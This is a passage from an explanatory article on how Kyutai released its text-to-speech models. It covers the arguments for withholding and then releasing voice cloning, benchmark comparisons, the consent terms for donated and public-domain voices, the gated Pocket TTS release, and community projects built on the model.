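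Kyutai also asked people which of two clips sounded more like the reference, with 1,600 comparisons per language, and converted the answers into Elo ratings. By those ratings, English listeners would choose Kyutai TTS, run in short pieces, over CSM about 63 percent of the time, but over Chatterbox only 53 percent, which is within the margin of error of an even split. Chatterbox had a much lower automatic score than CSM, yet people found it more convincing, so the automatic score is a poor guide to whether a clone would fool someone.

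The restriction mattered more in French. Dia, the only open competitor that supported French, scored more than 24 points below Kyutai TTS on monologues. Judging by the ratings, listeners would prefer Kyutai TTS to Dia 95 percent of the time. Even the commercial ElevenLabs models scored far lower than Kyutai TTS. This gap may not have lasted long, since Zeghidour and colleagues note that a multilingual version of Chatterbox came out too late for their tests.

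Speed also matters, because someone who wanted to impersonate people in many live calls at once would gain more from Kyutai's fast, streaming model than from an extra point of speaker similarity. CSM, by comparison, barely kept up with real time on a single request in Kyutai's tests. But live cloning wasn't new either, since CosyVoice 2 had offered it openly since 2024.

### The smaller model that can clone

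Kyutai justified releasing a voice-cloning model, the 750-million-parameter one from the VoXtream2 comparison, by comparing it with existing models. It has no speaker encoder and clones a voice by continuing from a recording. In English, it scored 74.9 percent for similarity, against 80.9 for the main model in short pieces. On the model card, Kyutai writes that this is in line with existing models like CSM and that "it thus seems safe to open source it".

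The argument is that a release adds little marginal risk if equally good tools are already available. CSM's average was 74.4 percent, so the comparison is accurate. But these averages combine monologues and dialogues. On monologues alone, the main model was also roughly level with CSM, so the same argument would have supported releasing the main model's encoder, at least for English. The main model's support for French is the better reason to treat the two models differently, because the smaller one speaks only English.

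Kyutai doesn't explain why a score of 75 percent would be safe and 81 percent would not. Neither figure measures how often a clone deceives a listener or a bank's voice check. The smaller model also has no watermark, although the paper lists resilient watermarking among the conditions for public access to cloning. The paper doesn't explain why Kyutai held back a larger variant with 32 tokens per frame, which scored 0.71 for similarity on a separate test of read English, compared with 0.67 for the released version.

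### Objections and a reply

One objection to withholding the encoder is that outsiders can't properly evaluate voice cloning without it. In a January 2026 Hacker News discussion, *Pocket TTS*, a user comparing a later Kyutai model with a competitor wrote that its voice cloning was "walled so I can't tell". With Kyutai TTS 1.6B, researchers can repeat tests that use the published voices, but they can't check how well the model copies a voice of their own choosing.

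A broader objection is that the restriction burdens honest users while fraudsters switch to another model. The English results support this. The best reply is that a lab can publish an encoder later but can't withdraw it once it is out. If every developer releases whatever matches the best existing tool, each release also helps set the standard for the next. Kyutai lost little by waiting to see whether better safeguards would appear, and in French the delay did keep a substantially better cloning tool out of circulation for a time.

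This reply does not help people with a legitimate need for a particular voice, such as someone who is losing the ability to speak and wants an assistant that sounds like them. Kyutai mentioned accessibility tools among the uses people had suggested for Unmute. But to run the downloaded model in their own voice, users had to donate a recording to the public catalogue, where anyone else could use the voice too.

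## The voices offered instead, and the release of cloning in 2026

In place of voice cloning, Kyutai offered a public repository of voices. It said it wanted people's voices to be cloned only with their consent, so it matters what the people in the repository had agreed to.

### Where the voices came from

For each speaker, Kyutai's voice repository has a short recording and an embedding for Kyutai TTS 1.6B. Most of the recordings come from collections that others had already published.

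| Source | What Kyutai took from it | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| VCTK, an English speech corpus | Sentence 23 from every speaker, usually the longest | CC BY 4.0 |
| Expresso, a corpus of expressive speech | Conversation clips of about ten seconds in various styles, such as laughing or confused | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| EARS, a speech corpus | Ten seconds of free speech from each of 107 speakers, plus a range of emotions from two of them | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
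| CML-TTS, a corpus of audiobook readings | French voices | CC BY 4.0 |
| Voice-Zero, a selection from the audiobook project LibriVox | A few voices | CC0 |
| Alba MacKenna, a voice actor | Characters such as a merchant and an announcer | CC BY 4.0 |
| Kyutai's Unmute website | Kyutai's own recordings | CC0 |
| Kyutai's Unmute website | A 1940 speech by Charles de Gaulle | Assumed to be in the public domain |
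| Voice donations | 228 volunteers | CC0 |

CC BY allows any use that credits the source, CC BY-NC excludes commercial use, and CC0 waives copyright. A company can therefore build a product on the Kyutai TTS weights, but it can't use the Expresso or EARS voices in that product.

These are copyright licences, which determine who may copy a recording. A speaker can agree to copying without agreeing to let strangers generate new speech in their voice. Kyutai gives a licence for each source but doesn't describe what the speakers in the older collections agreed to.

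Their situations probably differ a good deal. MacKenna is a professional who performed invented characters, although one set began as private recordings for a client. The VCTK speakers contributed to a research corpus whose name stands for Voice Cloning Toolkit, but that is different from joining a public menu of voices. The audiobook readers recorded books for people to listen to, and a volunteer who gives up the copyright in a chapter hasn't obviously agreed to have their voice used to read anything else.

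De Gaulle died in 1970 and never agreed to this use of his voice. According to the repository's note on the clip, "it's safe to assume this recording is in the public domain" because of its age, which may settle the question of copyright but not of consent.

### Donating a voice

The volunteers who donated recordings gave the clearest consent to cloning, because Kyutai told them what could happen. Kyutai (2025) published the *Unmute Voice Donation Project Terms of Use* on 26 June 2025, a week before releasing the model.

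Donors first gave an email address and chose how Kyutai could use the recording. They had to let it train its TTS models on the recording, publish the voice in an open dataset, or both. They also declared that they were adults and that the voice was their own.

The donor then recorded a short sample in a natural voice, without copyrighted text or personal details. Kyutai also asked for a few random sentences, such as "The dots are only on the back", and checked that the same person had spoken both. According to Kyutai's privacy policy, the check was meant to ensure that the sample came from the donor and wasn't an existing recording. It makes it hard to submit a clip of a celebrity, who is unlikely to have said those sentences, but would be weaker against someone who used another cloning tool to produce both recordings. Kyutai relied on the declaration for the donor's age.

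If a donor agreed to publication, Kyutai could release both the recording and the embedding for anyone to use, including commercially. Kyutai advertised the donations as anonymous and asked donors not to identify themselves in the recording, but a voice can itself identify someone. Kyutai acknowledges in its privacy policy that others may use embeddings to identify speakers as well as to mimic them.

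Publishing the recordings also exposed donors to voice cloning, the risk that withholding the encoder was supposed to reduce. Anyone can put the recordings into another cloning tool, so withholding the encoder did little to protect donors, though it could protect people whose voices were not in the repository. Kyutai warned donors that some users might "replicate your voice and use it to say things that you never said".

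An acceptable use policy forbids unlawful uses of the dataset, but Kyutai told donors that it had "very limited means to enforce this policy". The policy is also hard to reconcile with CC0, which is meant to let people use a work without conditions.

Donors can withdraw their consent by email at any time. Under its privacy policy, Kyutai then deletes the voice from its own databases and from the public datasets it controls. It requires users of the datasets to check for withdrawals, but it can't guarantee that people who already have a copy will stop using it. The terms of use are narrower and mention only internal databases and releases still in preparation. Neither document covers models that Kyutai has already trained on the voice.

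The project ran until February 2026 and received 374 submissions, of which 228, or 61 percent, passed verification. Kyutai doesn't say why the others failed, so the figure can't show how many people tried to submit someone else's voice.

Two of the donated voices became built-in voices in Pocket TTS, Kyutai's next TTS model, under the names Javert and Marius. The model's README lists 26 voices, including these two and twelve from VCTK. It refers users to the voice repository for each voice's licence, but the repository's description doesn't cover the Italian, Spanish, German and Portuguese voices.

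### A smaller model with cloning included

Kyutai released Pocket TTS on 13 January 2026, about six months after Kyutai TTS 1.6B. This time cloning was a main selling point. In its list of announcements, Kyutai describes the model as "A tiny TTS with any voice you like".

Pocket TTS has 100 million parameters, far fewer than Kyutai TTS 1.6B, and runs on an ordinary laptop processor. On a MacBook Air M4 it uses two processor cores and generates speech about six times faster than real time. The first audio arrives after about 200 milliseconds. Kyutai tried running it on a graphics processor and saw no speedup, because the model is small and handles one request at a time.

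The method comes from *Continuous Audio Language Models* (Rouard, Orsini and colleagues, 2025). Earlier Kyutai models represent sound with audio tokens, which discard some detail, so higher quality requires more tokens and more computing. The new method describes each frame of sound with continuous numbers instead. At every step, a large network summarizes what came before, and a small network generates the next frame from that summary. The small network uses consistency modeling, which turns random noise into a finished result in very few steps. A decoder then converts the frames into sound.

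Pocket TTS also clones voices differently. It directly processes the speaker's recording before the text, without a separate speaker encoder. According to *phoonnx pocket tts*, a community repackaging of the model, a voice is the network's state after it processes that recording. Users can save this state to a file and load it later, which is much faster than processing the recording each time.

In *Meet Pocket TTS*, Harvey (2026) reported that five seconds of audio are enough to copy a person's tone, accent and emotion, and the acoustics of the room. He suggested that someone with ALS, a disease that can take away the ability to speak, could store their voice on a laptop while they can still speak. This answers one objection to the 2025 restriction, because users no longer have to make their voice public to use it with a downloaded Kyutai model.

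Harvey also wrote, incorrectly, that voice cloning had until then meant sending audio to someone else's servers. Chatterbox, CosyVoice 2 and other open models could already clone voices on a user's own machine. Pocket TTS made local cloning practical on cheaper hardware.

### The gate

The version of Pocket TTS with cloning is a gated release. Before they can download the weights, users must log in, share their contact information with Kyutai, and accept a list of prohibited uses on the model card. The list includes "voice impersonation or cloning without explicit and lawful consent", fraudulent calls, and presenting generated speech as a genuine recording.

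The gate gives Kyutai a record of who accepted the terms, which might discourage some people from misusing the model. But the model card describes no check on whether the person whose voice is being cloned has agreed.

Some users objected to the gate. One complained in the Hacker News discussion about having to create an account on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the model, connect it on the command line and provide contact details. The user argued that only a minimal program for running the model was available without the gate.

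Others doubted that the list of prohibited uses had any legal force. The code has an MIT licence, which permits use "without restriction", so several commenters thought the list contradicted the licence. One replied that the copyright holder can set whatever terms it likes, and that the two documents together amounted to a new licence. Another pointed out that the MIT licence might cover only the code, not the weights. None of them cited a court ruling. A separate objection was that the ban is too broad, because satire can be a legitimate reason to imitate someone without permission.

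The consent rule also conflicts with Kyutai's own voice repository. Its recordings, which Kyutai offers for use with both Pocket TTS and the 1.6B model, include the voice of de Gaulle, who can't have given explicit consent.

The weights have a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows redistribution, and others have reposted them without the gate.

Kyutai also publishes a version without cloning, which anyone can download freely, with saved states for the ready-made voices. This version is enough for many products, and soniqo's *Pocket TTS 100M ONNX INT8*, a compressed edition for devices, builds on it. In April 2026, Kyutai's Hugging Face page showed 35,800 downloads for this version and 32,600 for the one with cloning. The older 750-million-parameter model, which also clones voices, had 100,000. These counts can include repeated and automated downloads, so they don't measure how many people chose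 each model.

### Why Kyutai may have changed its policy

Pocket TTS, whose authors include Zeghidour, came out four months after the paper that had set three conditions for public access to cloning: terms of use, voice verification and watermarks. Pocket TTS came with terms of use, but in the README and model card Kyutai doesn't mention the other two safeguards or give a reason for the change.

One possible reason is the argument that Kyutai had already used for its 750-million-parameter model, that a release adds little risk if equally good tools are available. Outside tests suggest that this was true of Pocket TTS in English. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CuteTTS*, compared it with other cloning models, including their own. They measured similarity by having a speaker-recognition network convert the reference and the generated speech into vectors, then calculating how closely the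 vectors pointed in the same direction. These are some of their results for English on the Seed-TTS test set:

| Model | Parameters | Word error rate (%) | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket TTS | 0.1 billion | 1.63 | 50.7 |
| MOSS-TTS-Nano | 0.1 billion | 4.62 | 49.9 |
| ZipVoice | 0.1 billion | 1.70 | 69.7 |
| F5-TTS | 0.3 billion | 1.83 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.7 billion | 1.66 | 71.4 |
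| CuteTTS | 0.2 billion | 2.04 | 76.5 |

Pocket TTS had the lowest word error rate of the models compared, but one of the lowest similarity scores. Its small size doesn't fully explain the low similarity, because ZipVoice, which has about the same number of parameters, scored 19 points higher. ZipVoice and F5-TTS were available before Pocket TTS, so by this measure people who wanted a close copy of an English voice already had better options.

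However, Kyutai's 2025 tests had shown that listeners can find a clone convincing even when its automatic score is low. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to compare the models on sound quality and naturalness, but not on how much a clone resembled the speaker. One Hacker News user thought that Pocket TTS's cloning "worked much better than expected".

French matters more, because Kyutai TTS 1.6B had been well ahead of its open competitors in that language. Pocket TTS spoke only English at first, but in April 2026 Kyutai added French, German, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. In *M5-TTS*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured Pocket TTS's speaker similarity at 0.61 in English, 0.54 in German and 0.53 in French. The English figure is well above the 50.7 out of 100 that Zhang and colleagues found, so scores from different tests can't be compared directly, and the French score doesn't show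 how far Pocket TTS falls short of the 1.6B model. The scores do suggest that the cloning Kyutai released is weaker in French than in English.

### What people built with it

Developers soon adapted Pocket TTS for web browsers, phones and small computers such as the Raspberry Pi. Kyutai links to many of their projects in the README. Several are reading aids, including a screen reader for web pages and a tool that reads text aloud in games and other programs. Another is a chat server whose developer advertises that it can "Clone any voice with just 20 seconds of audio".

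The list also includes Sonorus, a modification for the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* that lets players talk to any named character "with their original voice". Those voices belong to actors, and the entry doesn't say whether they agreed. If they didn't, the project breaks the rule against cloning without explicit consent. Yet Kyutai has promoted it since at least February 2026, when it appeared in the model's documentation. A game modification is far less harmful than a fraudulent phone call, but this raises doubts about how strictly Kyutai applies its rule.

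Some users didn't have consent in mind. In the Hacker News discussion, one asked where to find good recordings of Majel Barrett, the late actress who voiced the computer in *Star Trek*.

### The encoder that remains private

Kyutai has not extended the new policy to the older model, Kyutai TTS 1.6B. Its April 2026 list of published TTS models included no speaker encoder for the 1.6B model, whose files had not changed since September 2025. In September 2026, Kyutai offered cloning on its text-to-speech page only with Pocket TTS. For the 1.6B model, it still invited visitors to donate their voices, seven months after the donation project had ended.
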